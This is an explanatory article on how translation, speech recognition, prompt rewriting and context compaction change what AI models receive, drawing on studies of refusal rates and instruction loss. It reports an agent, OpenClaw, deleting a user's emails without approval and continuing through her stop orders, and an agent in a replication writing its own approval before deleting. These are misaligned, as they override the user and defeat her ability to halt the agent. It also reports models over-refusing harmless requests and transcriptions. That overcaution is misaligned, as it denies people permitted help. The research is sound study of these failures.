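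The opposite error is to answer a harmful request after preprocessing has obscured its meaning. This is often harmless, because a model that receives "balm" instead of "bomb" explains how to make a balm. It is dangerous when preprocessing removes the warning sign but leaves the rest of the request intact. For example, a caller might mention feeling suicidal and then ask about a medicine. If the speech recognizer omits the mention of suicide, the model receives only a routine question about the medicine.

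### Two explanations for differences between languages

Models often refuse more requests in one language than in another. Translation may have changed the requests, in which case a better translator is needed. For example, a translator may soften a threat, or translate "kill" in "kill a computer process" with a verb that applies only to living things. The model may also respond differently to requests whose meaning hasn't changed, perhaps because most of its safety training was in English. In that case, the model itself needs to be improved.

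Researchers usually study this by translating English test prompts into other languages and giving the model the translations directly. A product that translates users' requests into English first would largely avoid the second problem, but not the first.

### Checking that a translation keeps the intent

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (October 2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. The collections include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, real conversations and maths problems. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of translation instructions and helped choose among them after a trial in Thai. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then did most of the translation. Its instructions were to preserve any harmful intent exactly, to make the request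 neither safer nor more harmful, and not to answer it.

These instructions matter because a language model used as a translator has its own safety training and may refuse to translate a request, or soften it without flagging the change. In the Thai trial, some of GPT-4o's outputs looked like refusals. In the full run, 978 of the 6,820 translations in two of the collections failed the automatic checks, which also catch missing messages and broken formatting. The researchers retranslated the failures from the English until only four remained. Dropping the failures could have made the test milder if harmful requests fail more often than harmless ones. In a working product, a translator's refusal would stop the request before the main model received it.

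A complete, well-formed translation can still have the wrong meaning, so Al Sahili and colleagues ran further checks. Software that identifies languages found that 1.2% of the translations were still in English, and the researchers excluded these from their comparisons. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, then checked the intent in two ways:

- **Separately.** Gemma labelled each English safety prompt and each translation as harmful or harmless, without seeing the other version. The labels matched in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% harmless in translation.
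- **Side by side.** Gemma compared each translation with its original. It judged that 99.6% kept the intent or, for maths problems, the mathematical content.

The true rate of changed intent is probably somewhere between these two results. The separate labels overstate it because Gemma makes mistakes in English too, agreeing with the collections' own labels on only 88.7% of prompts. Its agreement on translations was at most 3.5 points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much error translation added. The side-by-side figure probably understates the rate, since language models tend to be lenient judges. Most label changes involved borderline requests. Labels matched for 99.2% of the translations in a collection of plainly harmful requests, but for only about 90% in two collections that contrast safe and unsafe ones. Al Sahili and colleagues have designed a check by bilingual people, but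 it has no results yet.

### Refusals of direct requests

The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same requests in English and the 11 other languages. The table shows some results for XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

| Language | Llama refuses unsafe requests | Qwen refuses unsafe requests | Qwen refuses safe requests |
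|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5% | 81.5% | 6.4% |
| Russian | 93.7% | 83.1% | 18.1% |
| Chinese | 91.2% | 80.8% | 13.0% |
| Hindi | 86.4% | 83.9% | 19.8% |
| Persian | 84.8% | 76.6% | 22.9% |
| Polish | 84.4% | 80.7% | 17.1% |
| Turkish | 69.5% | 75.1% | 20.6% |

Llama refused significantly fewer unsafe requests in nine of the 11 languages than in English, and its refusals of safe requests didn't change significantly in any of them. Qwen refused about as many unsafe requests in most languages as it did in English, but it refused at least twice as many safe ones in every language. A Turkish speaker is therefore more likely than an English speaker to get a harmful answer from Llama, and about three times as likely to have a harmless request refused by Qwen.

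Qwen and Llama read the same translations, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause of Llama's larger drop in refusals. If the Turkish versions had been much milder than the English ones, Qwen's refusals of unsafe requests should have fallen about as far as Llama's, but they fell by 6 points and Llama's fell by 28.

By contrast, refusals of prompts written to get around a model's safety training rose in several languages, by as much as 41 points for Qwen in Bengali, and the answers became less harmful in every language. Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that this is because the models follow long, complicated prompts less well outside English, not because they were behaving more safely. The length limit also cut off more of the non-English answers, which could make them look less harmful.

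### Languages with little training text

Models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages in June 2026. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, 78.9% in the next seven, and only 43.9% in the last six (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). They hadn't stopped refusing altogether in those six, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8%, though it was fairly stable in Al Sahili and colleagues' study. The results don't conflict, because that study included none of these six languages.

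Aziz and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to recognize the harmful requests or recognized them and answered anyway. A model represents each prompt x internally as a long list of numbers, h(x). The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, using only the ten languages with the most text. The difference between the two averages gives a "harmfulness direction":

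v = (average for harmful − average for harmless) ÷ length of that difference.

A prompt's harmfulness score is then s(x) = h(x) · v, which measures how far its representation points in that direction.

The scores still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the six languages with the least text. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in those six languages than in the others, so fewer reached the range where the model usually refuses. When the researchers increased the signal inside the model, it refused many of the harmful requests it had previously answered.

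This suggests a repair that needs fairly little data. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations and adjusted it for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their method strengthens the signal for prompts classified as harmful and removes the signal for the rest. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. With the same examples, one existing method left the gap at 33.6 points and another reduced it to 6.8.

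These results mostly favour the second explanation. If translation had made the harmful requests harmless, their scores could not have distinguished them from the harmless requests. However, clumsy or softened translations might account for some of the drop in scores.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. The models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and an average of 67.4% in six other languages. In Igbo, the rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than in English with all the translations, and 23.3 points higher with only those that passed the strictest check on meaning and harmful intent. Faulty translations may therefore account for about 15% of the Igbo increase. This estimate is rough because the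 checkers were language models and no native speaker reviewed the translated requests.

Four commercial models opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They opened it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the increase was limited to harmful requests.

Nawal and colleagues also show that a harmless answer isn't always a refusal. Their four smallest models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10–48% in the four languages with the least text. Among these models' answers that contained no harmful help, the share that were real refusals fell from 70.1% in English to 27.3% in Igbo. Most of the rest were unusable, for example because the model had misunderstood the request. A test that counts only harmful answers would record these unusable answers as safe, and the model might start giving harmful answers as its Igbo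 improved.

Translating such requests into English first would put them in a language where the model refuses more reliably. None of these three studies tested that, and the translator's errors and refusals would offset some of the benefit.

### Requests translated only in part

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether refusals depend on which part of a request is in another language. They divided each of 190 harmful English requests into two main parts and translated one or the other into Chinese or Spanish. The refusal rate differed by about 5.3 points depending on which part was translated, both for Gemini 2.5 Flash in either language and for DeepSeek in Spanish. For DeepSeek in Chinese, the difference was only half a point.

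Running several tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for their six planned tests, none of these four differences was significant. A 5-point effect may still exist, because 190 requests are too few to detect one reliably.

Two other results remained significant after correction. For DeepSeek, the choice of which part to translate made a difference that was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese. In a follow-up that the researchers added after seeing the first results, the Spanish difference for Mistral Small 4 was 13.7 points (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version. The two parts also differ in length, so the amount of translated text may matter as well as its role. A developer who mixes languages in a prompt should probably test refusals with that exact mixture.

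Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each prompt kept the intent of the original request. The model labelled 24 English prompts as having changed the intent, even though they were identical to the originals, which shows that automatic checks on intent can be unreliable.

### Speech that sounds harmful

Background sound can show that an alarming sentence is harmless. "How do I take him down quickly?" sounds like a threat, but less so if the microphone also picks up a video game. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio models use such clues. They combined synthetic spoken sentences with 50 background scenes, such as farms, kitchens and sports events, to make 500 recordings, and varied the voices to reach 3,000. People who checked a sample judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

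The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. A model may have a low rate because it understood the scene or because it seldom refuses anything, so it helps to compare this rate with its refusal rate for the same sentences without the background. The speech-only figures below are derived from the study's published scores.

| Model | Refuses the speech alone | Refuses the speech with a harmless background |
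|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |

GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background sounds as without them. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio refused far less often with them. These two models may have identified the scene from the sounds, or the sounds may have made the words harder to recognize.

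The speaker's voice sometimes affected refusals too. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of recordings with a male voice and 41.8% with a female voice, even though the words and background were the same. But Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models for gender, emotion or speed.

All 12 models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. Prompting a model to work through the whole scene before deciding also lowered the refusal rate, from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash in a separate comparison. Yang and colleagues caution that this approach may also reduce refusals of speech that is actually harmful. A system prompt that stressed safety generally made over-refusal worse, and in some cases the model refused every recording.

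These models all receive the sound directly. In a cascade, an ordinary transcript leaves out the video game sounds, so the language model receives only a question about taking someone down. Adding a short description of the background sounds to the transcript might prevent some of these refusals.

### A transcriber that refuses

A model can refuse even when its only task is to transcribe speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten audio models would transcribe 11,218 recordings of people with dysarthria more accurately if given a description of the speaker's diagnosis and speech. Dysarthria is impaired control of speech caused by conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy.

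Adding a clinical profile mostly didn't help, and Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings with a profile, compared with 2.4% without one. For short utterances like those people address to a digital assistant, the rate was 52%. The model treated the recorded words as an instruction to itself and answered with phrases such as "I cannot fulfill this request". In a cascade, the next model would receive that sentence as the user's own words, so someone who had said "call my sister" would appear to be refusing a request.

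In tests on two other models, unrelated text of the same length worsened the transcripts almost as much as the profile did, so the clinical details themselves may not be the cause. Extra instructions about transcription did less harm. Material that isn't part of the instructions seems to distract a model from its task.

Letting Gemma reason before answering cut its refusals to under 2%, but its word error rate with the profile stayed at about 50%. Whisper large-v3, which had no profile, had an error rate of 14.4% on the same recordings. A dedicated recognizer like Whisper is also less likely to treat speech as an instruction, because it is built to transcribe rather than carry out requests. Further training can help audio models too. Training another model, Voxtral-Small, on recordings with and without profiles lowered its error rate from 13.9% to about 6.6%, and the profile no longer hurt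 its accuracy.

A refusal in place of a transcript is easier to catch than most transcription errors because software can look for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill" and retry the audio with a different recognizer. People with dysarthria would benefit most from this check, since many have few other ways to use a voice assistant.

### Moderation that reads only the transcript

A company can monitor spoken conversations for threats, abuse or signs of self-harm by transcribing them and having a language model read the text. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested this with 24,000 synthetic English dialogues, each with one unsafe turn in one of eight categories and at one of five severity levels.

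Whisper's word error rate was higher on the unsafe turns than on the safe ones, at 1.95% compared with 1.45% for the large version and 5.27% compared with 3.01% for the small one. Both versions did noticeably worse on self-harm and on a general category for other worrying content. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the vocabulary in these categories is harder to recognize. A moderator may therefore get its least accurate transcripts in some of the conversations where a mistake is most serious.

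The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B rate each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. They measured how far the average score fell, compared with the original safe dialogues, at each level of severity:

sensitivity = the smallest of the five falls in the average safety score.

Sensitivity was 0.457 with the correct text, 0.282 with transcripts from the large Whisper model and 0.288 with those from the small one. Llama ranked the levels of severity almost as well from the transcripts as from the correct text, so the main loss was in separating unsafe dialogues from safe ones.

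Ivry and Watanabe attribute the loss to errors in the few words that make a turn unsafe, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The large Whisper got about one word in fifty wrong, so it must have transcribed many of the unsafe turns without any error, yet sensitivity fell by 38%. The small version made more than twice as many errors but did no worse. Differences in punctuation or layout may also have affected the scores.

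Replacing the transcript with audio doesn't clearly solve the problem. The best audio model in the main comparison had a sensitivity of about 0.23 when judging from audio alone, lower than Llama's with Whisper's transcripts. With both audio and text, some models graded severity more accurately and others less accurately.

Transcription errors can also make an innocent speaker look dangerous. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper's transcripts of people with aphasia sometimes included violence that nobody had mentioned. A moderator can catch such an error by listening to the recording before acting on a warning. But an error that makes an unsafe turn look harmless triggers no warning, so nobody has a reason to listen to the recording.

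## Software that rewrites the user's prompt

Some products change the user's words on purpose. An image generator may expand a short prompt into a paragraph before generating the image, and a search engine may replace a vague query with a more specific one. This often improves the results, but the software has to infer what the user left out, and it sometimes changes what the user specified.

### From DALL·E 3 to current image generators

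OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In a research paper on the system, Ramesh and others explain that earlier models often ignored words in a prompt, probably because they had learned from poor captions. OpenAI therefore trained DALL·E 3 on very detailed captions. As a result, an OpenAI employee wrote in the developer forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, the model worked best with detailed prompts, even for simple pictures. Many users write short prompts, so OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 expand them.

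OpenAI also used rewriting to apply its policies. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the system's risks, the rewriting removed the names of public figures, replaced branded objects with generic ones and added specific attributes to people the user had described only loosely. For example, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". OpenAI added the attributes because the people in its early test images were mostly white, young and female.

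OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for any. One rewritten prompt about a kingdom of potatoes included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Microsoft, which offered the same model to its customers, said the rewriting was meant to produce more diverse and higher-quality images "while maintaining intent".

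Developers who used DALL·E 3 through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model, could read the new prompt in a field called `revised_prompt`. They couldn't turn rewriting off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in another forum thread, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. They could only add a request to leave the prompt alone, which didn't always work. A user in the first thread wrote that the prompt "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" already had full detail, but the software still added a sky-blue backdrop and leaves like knights guarding a castle. People using an app built on DALL·E 3 saw the new prompt only if the app's developer chose to display it.

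In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't mention prompt rewriting, so this explanation is not evidence that rewriting caused the errors.

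Both cases are in the past, but automatic rewriting is still common. According to OpenAI's documentation from late 2026, the main language model automatically revises image prompts, and developers can still read the revised version. In the documentation's example, the user asks for "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and describes both animals as "cute and friendly". The user's wording doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf, so the rewriting model had to choose, much as a translator has to choose a pronoun.

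Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for the Imagen 3 and 4 models. It is on by default, but developers can turn it off. In the example, an 18-word prompt asks for a Van Gogh-style painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. Two rewrites each run to well over a hundred words and keep everything the user asked for, but one specifies a tuxedo and the other a suit with a black jacket. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so developers can't check how the tool changed a longer prompt, in which the user has usually specified more.

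### What a rewrite can change

Suppose a user types "Pencil sketch of two hens outside a Tesco, no people". The software might rewrite this as follows, with the user's own words in bold:

> A detailed **pencil sketch** of **two** plump brown **hens** pecking at crumbs **outside a** busy supermarket on a sunny morning, as shoppers walk past.

The user didn't mention the hens' colour, the crumbs or the weather. The image model has to draw the hens somehow, so these additions may help. The rewriting model changed "Tesco" to "supermarket" because the developer's policy is to remove brand names. The user may not like that, but the developer intended it and could tell the user about it. The shoppers are a mistake. Supermarkets usually have shoppers, so the rewriting model added some and dropped the user's instruction "no people". The user sees only the finished picture and will probably blame the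 image model.

*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) gives rules for labelling changes like these. A rewrite has drifted if it removes or contradicts a style, object or attribute in the original, or if it contradicts a number or a relationship between objects. Compatible additions such as "plump brown" don't count as drift. Dropping "two" doesn't count either unless the rewrite implies a different number, but without "two" the image model might draw five hens. The rules also don't clearly cover "no people", because they mostly deal with things the user wants in the picture.

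### An experiment with silent rewriting

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting affected people who wanted a particular picture. Each of 1,893 participants wrote at least ten prompts in December 2023 to reproduce a target image as closely as possible, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to the older DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction that prevented most of the rewriting. The participants didn't know that software might change their prompts.

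The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Without most of the rewriting, DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 on average. Rewriting reduced this advantage by 58% (95% interval 40% to 76%), to 0.0069. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn from their attempts, because it is hard to see the effect of changing one word if the software changes many others at the same time. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts through DALL·E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, mostly by trial and error.

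This task is a hard test for a rewriter because each participant had an exact picture to match. Someone who wants any attractive picture of a sunflower may be happier with the detail a rewriter adds. Google Cloud warns that turning off Imagen's rewriter may affect how closely the images match the prompt, but gives no figures.

### Rewriting prompts for chatbots

There is more evidence that rewriting helps when the output is text. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected real chatbot conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied with an answer, then had a language model rewrite the prompt that led to it. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompt and answered the new version, the new answer beat the original in about 80% of cases. With GPT-4o mini, the new answer was better 68% of the time in conversations of fewer than five turns and 81% in longer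 ones, probably because a longer conversation gives the rewriter more evidence of what the user wants.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting. The study covered only prompts that had already led to a poor answer, and GPT-4o also judged the results, although human judges broadly agreed with it. The strength of the answering model matters too. Rewrites by Llama-3-8B, a small model, won only 36% of comparisons when the same model answered them, but 59% when GPT-4o did.

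The rewriter also had to make assumptions. One user's entire prompt was "Ruleta Casino", and only that user could have confirmed what it meant. Sarkar and colleagues had the rewriter list its assumptions, and a product could show the user such a list before acting on it.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Rewriting a prompt can affect the answer even if the meaning stays the same. In *Lost in Translation* (September 2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens studied how a prompt's fluency affects answers to writing tasks, such as drafting an email or editing a text. They had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at several levels of fluency, from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). One low-level translation of a request for an email begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese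 food to classmate". The high-level version makes the same request in correct English.

People rated how well 100 sampled translations kept the original meaning, giving an average of 4.13 out of 5. The researchers then gave 5,000 of the English prompts to 34 open models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The scoring model saw a good reference translation instead of the prompt that had produced the answer, so it could judge whether the answer met the original request even if that prompt's English was clumsy.

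A one-point increase in one of these qualities was associated with an increase of 0.04–0.14 points in the answer's score. Content and mechanics had the largest effects. The researchers left organization out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other qualities. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If each point adds the same amount, moving from level 1 to level 4 in the quality with the largest effect would raise the score by about 0.42 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

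The answers rarely repeated spelling or grammar mistakes from the prompt, but they tended to share its weak organization and limited vocabulary. The pattern varied across tasks and aspects of writing. In a separate comparison of pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with worse answers, as was richer vocabulary in fiction writing.

Some of the effect may come from changes in meaning. A score of 4.13 means some information may have been lost, and text at the lowest content level was supposed to contain vague ideas, which are hard to write without making the request vaguer. Changes in meaning are less likely to explain the result for mechanics, because a misspelling seldom changes what the user wants. The scoring model's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.55). But Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with the effect,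 since rewording maths problems as casual speech made a small model less accurate.

A rewriter that corrected only spelling and punctuation might help people who write in a second language, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

### Keeping a rewrite close to the request

To measure drift, researchers need some evidence of what the user meant. *CQC-RAG* (2026), which rewrites search queries, converts the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and requires the two lists to have a similarity of at least 0.85. This check takes little computation, but two sentences can score as very similar even when one has an extra "not".

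The user's next query can be better evidence of what they meant. In *WeFair*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) studied video search on the Chinese app WeChat. When someone clicks nothing, searches again in different words and then watches a video for more than ten seconds, the second query is often a clearer version of the first. They used language models to remove query pairs in which the person had moved on to something else.

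They distinguish two kinds of error. A rewrite is a *hallucination* if it adds details that neither the query nor the user's recent activity supports. It is *intent drift* if recent activity supports the change but the user wants something else now. For example, a user might search for "crepe cake" to watch people eating it, and the software might turn the query into a search for recipes.

| Rewriter | Matches the user's need | Intent drift | Hallucination | Queries correctly left alone |
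|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeWrite-2B | 68.6% | 16.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| WeFair-2B | 84.0% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 54.0% |

The first three percentages are shares of the queries that needed rewriting, and the last is a share of those that didn't. WeWrite is an earlier method that WeChat used, run here on a model the same size as WeFair's. Gemini drifted least but left more of the unclear queries unchanged. Models that reason at length before answering are too slow for live search.

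Much of WeFair's improvement came from a strict reward in its final stage of training. It rewarded the model only for reproducing exactly what the user typed next, or for leaving a query alone when it needed no change. In versions that also rewarded similar wording, finding videos people watched or another model's approval, the share of queries correctly left alone fell from 55% to 14–17%. *Sem-DPO* (2025) identifies a related problem in image generation, where rewriters trained on people's preferences can drift from the original prompt because people may prefer a picture that isn't what the user asked for.

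Keeping the original request also helps. WeFair, which rewrites about 42% of live queries, runs each rewrite as an additional search and ranks videos by their relevance to both versions. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) uses the original query to decide which rewrites to trust. A chatbot could similarly give the main model the user's own words alongside the rewrite.

For image generation, *Maestro* (2025) checks rewritten prompts against the user's intent. Its developers had noticed that a language model may "fix" a fantastical prompt because the scene is illogical, and that such changes can build up over repeated rewrites. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks the user visual questions, which avoids some of the guessing about what they want.

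In a ten-day test on WeChat, people reworded their searches 2.35% less often with WeFair than with the earlier system. But keeping the original query didn't prevent every error. One user looking for a particular city's education account searched for "education account", which WeFair rewrote as "Education Bureau video account". Videos from the right account took the top two places in the comparison system's results, but the account didn't appear in WeFair's first six.

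## Summaries that drop the user's instructions

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model work with a person's email, calendar and files. Yue had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

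Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during this step. This is Yue's own diagnosis, and confirming it would require checking the summary.

Compaction doesn't explain everything that happened. A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept running commands to delete email. A summary of older messages is unlikely to have removed such recent orders. The agent may not have read them until it had finished a batch of commands. According to commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but Yue's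 messages all contained other words. Yue finally ran to the computer and ended the program's processes.

A leftover instruction to be proactive may also have been a cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction, but Yue had just brought the instruction up, so this is weak evidence that the agent had retained it all along.

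### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its *context window*. Everything the agent reads counts towards the limit, including the full text of each email. OpenClaw's *Compaction* page describes a typical procedure:

1. **Trigger.** The software starts compaction when the conversation approaches the limit, or when the model returns an error because the conversation is too long.
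2. **Summary.** It sends the older messages to a language model, by default the one the agent already uses, with a prompt asking for a summary.
3. **Replacement.** The summary takes the place of those messages. The most recent messages usually stay as they were.

The trigger is often a fixed fraction of the window. If H is the conversation, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the size of the window and α the chosen fraction, compaction starts when

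ℓ(H) ≥ αL.

With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, that happens at about 102,000 tokens. Some services use a fixed number instead. AWS's *Compaction* page gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

The user may not notice that a summary has dropped their instructions. OpenClaw runs compaction silently by default. It keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model works from the summary. OpenAI returns its compacted version encrypted and tells developers it isn't meant to be human-readable, so a user can't check it for missing instructions.

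A *side constraint* is a user's standing instruction about how a task may be done. Removing it leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. Without Yue's last few words, for example, the request is still a complete request to sort an inbox. An agent might summarize its work like this:

> Goal: clean up the inbox. Done: reviewed 300 emails and found 120 promotions. Next: delete the promotions and review the remaining 160.

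This damage is easy to miss because the summary reads like a sensible plan. If the user then writes "keep going", the agent may take that as permission to delete.

Summaries tend to favour the user's goal over constraints because the model is prompted to help the work continue. The agent can't continue without the goal, but it can continue incorrectly without the constraints. A constraint such as "don't delete anything yet" is also easy to overlook because the user may say it only once and the agent obeys it by doing nothing, so later messages may never mention it.

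### Repeating the inbox task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SpeechEvalX, tested Yue's explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* (August 2026). They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

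| | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary left out the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8%).

These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the point of compaction and continued each run with five different phrases, so the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries. The agent was also further into the task after compaction, when it may have been more likely to start deleting even without compaction. The comparison between 30 and 13 avoids this second problem because both groups continued from the same summaries and inbox.

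Restating the constraint didn't always work. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. The summary may already have changed "suggest deletions" to "delete", which would leave the agent with two conflicting instructions.

### Measuring the loss with CONPACT

Wang and colleagues then built CONPACT, a larger test of whether side constraints survive compaction. They wrote 15 constraints of five types:

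- **Action:** what the agent may do, such as drafting emails without sending them.
- **Information:** what it may reveal, such as never including the user's name.
- **Process:** how it should work, such as searching the web before answering.
- **Preference:** which of several good options to choose, such as metric units.
- **Output:** what the reply should look like, such as bullet points only.

The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long conversations in each of three settings, giving 750 cases per setting. Most conversations were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. In a check of 50 summaries, its verdicts all matched a person's.

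On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. The table shows the results for the six combinations of model and prompt that produce a summary. The general prompt calls for whatever would help the work continue. OpenClaw's prompt also has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Summarizer | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
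| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% average also includes two cruder methods that kept almost none of the constraints. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model rates as unimportant. Without them, the average is about 23%. But the range matters more than either average, since the same model with the same prompt kept 98.0% of constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on longer conversations, of about 220,000 tokens, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

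The chat setting may be unrealistically hard. Each conversation joins more than a hundred separate chats on loosely related topics, so a summarizer might treat an instruction from the first chat as no longer applicable. However, the constraints began with "For the rest of this session", and the other two settings are more coherent.

### From the summary to the agent's behaviour

To find out whether the loss affected behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a new request and two possible responses, only one of which respected the constraint. In the tool-use setting, it chose correctly 46.1% of the time when nobody had stated the constraint. With a summary made using OpenClaw's prompt, this rose to 60.7%. With the constraint added after the summary, it reached 98.4%. The researchers combine these figures into

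effective retention = (with summary − without constraint) ÷ (constraint added after summary − without constraint).

Here the summary preserved (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%, of the constraint's possible effect.

The model chose correctly only 65.1% of the time when it had the whole conversation, including the constraint at the start. Avoiding compaction therefore isn't enough, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier. A summary followed by a clear statement of the constraint worked much better than the full conversation.

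CONPACT also includes 126 constraints that people wrote in real software issues, which coding agents then worked on. One told the developer to ignore certain error messages. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked. After compaction, the model chose the compliant response 80–86% of the time, compared with 93–98% when the constraint came after the summary. Many of these constraints may describe what a competent programmer would do anyway.

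### Position, repetition and wording

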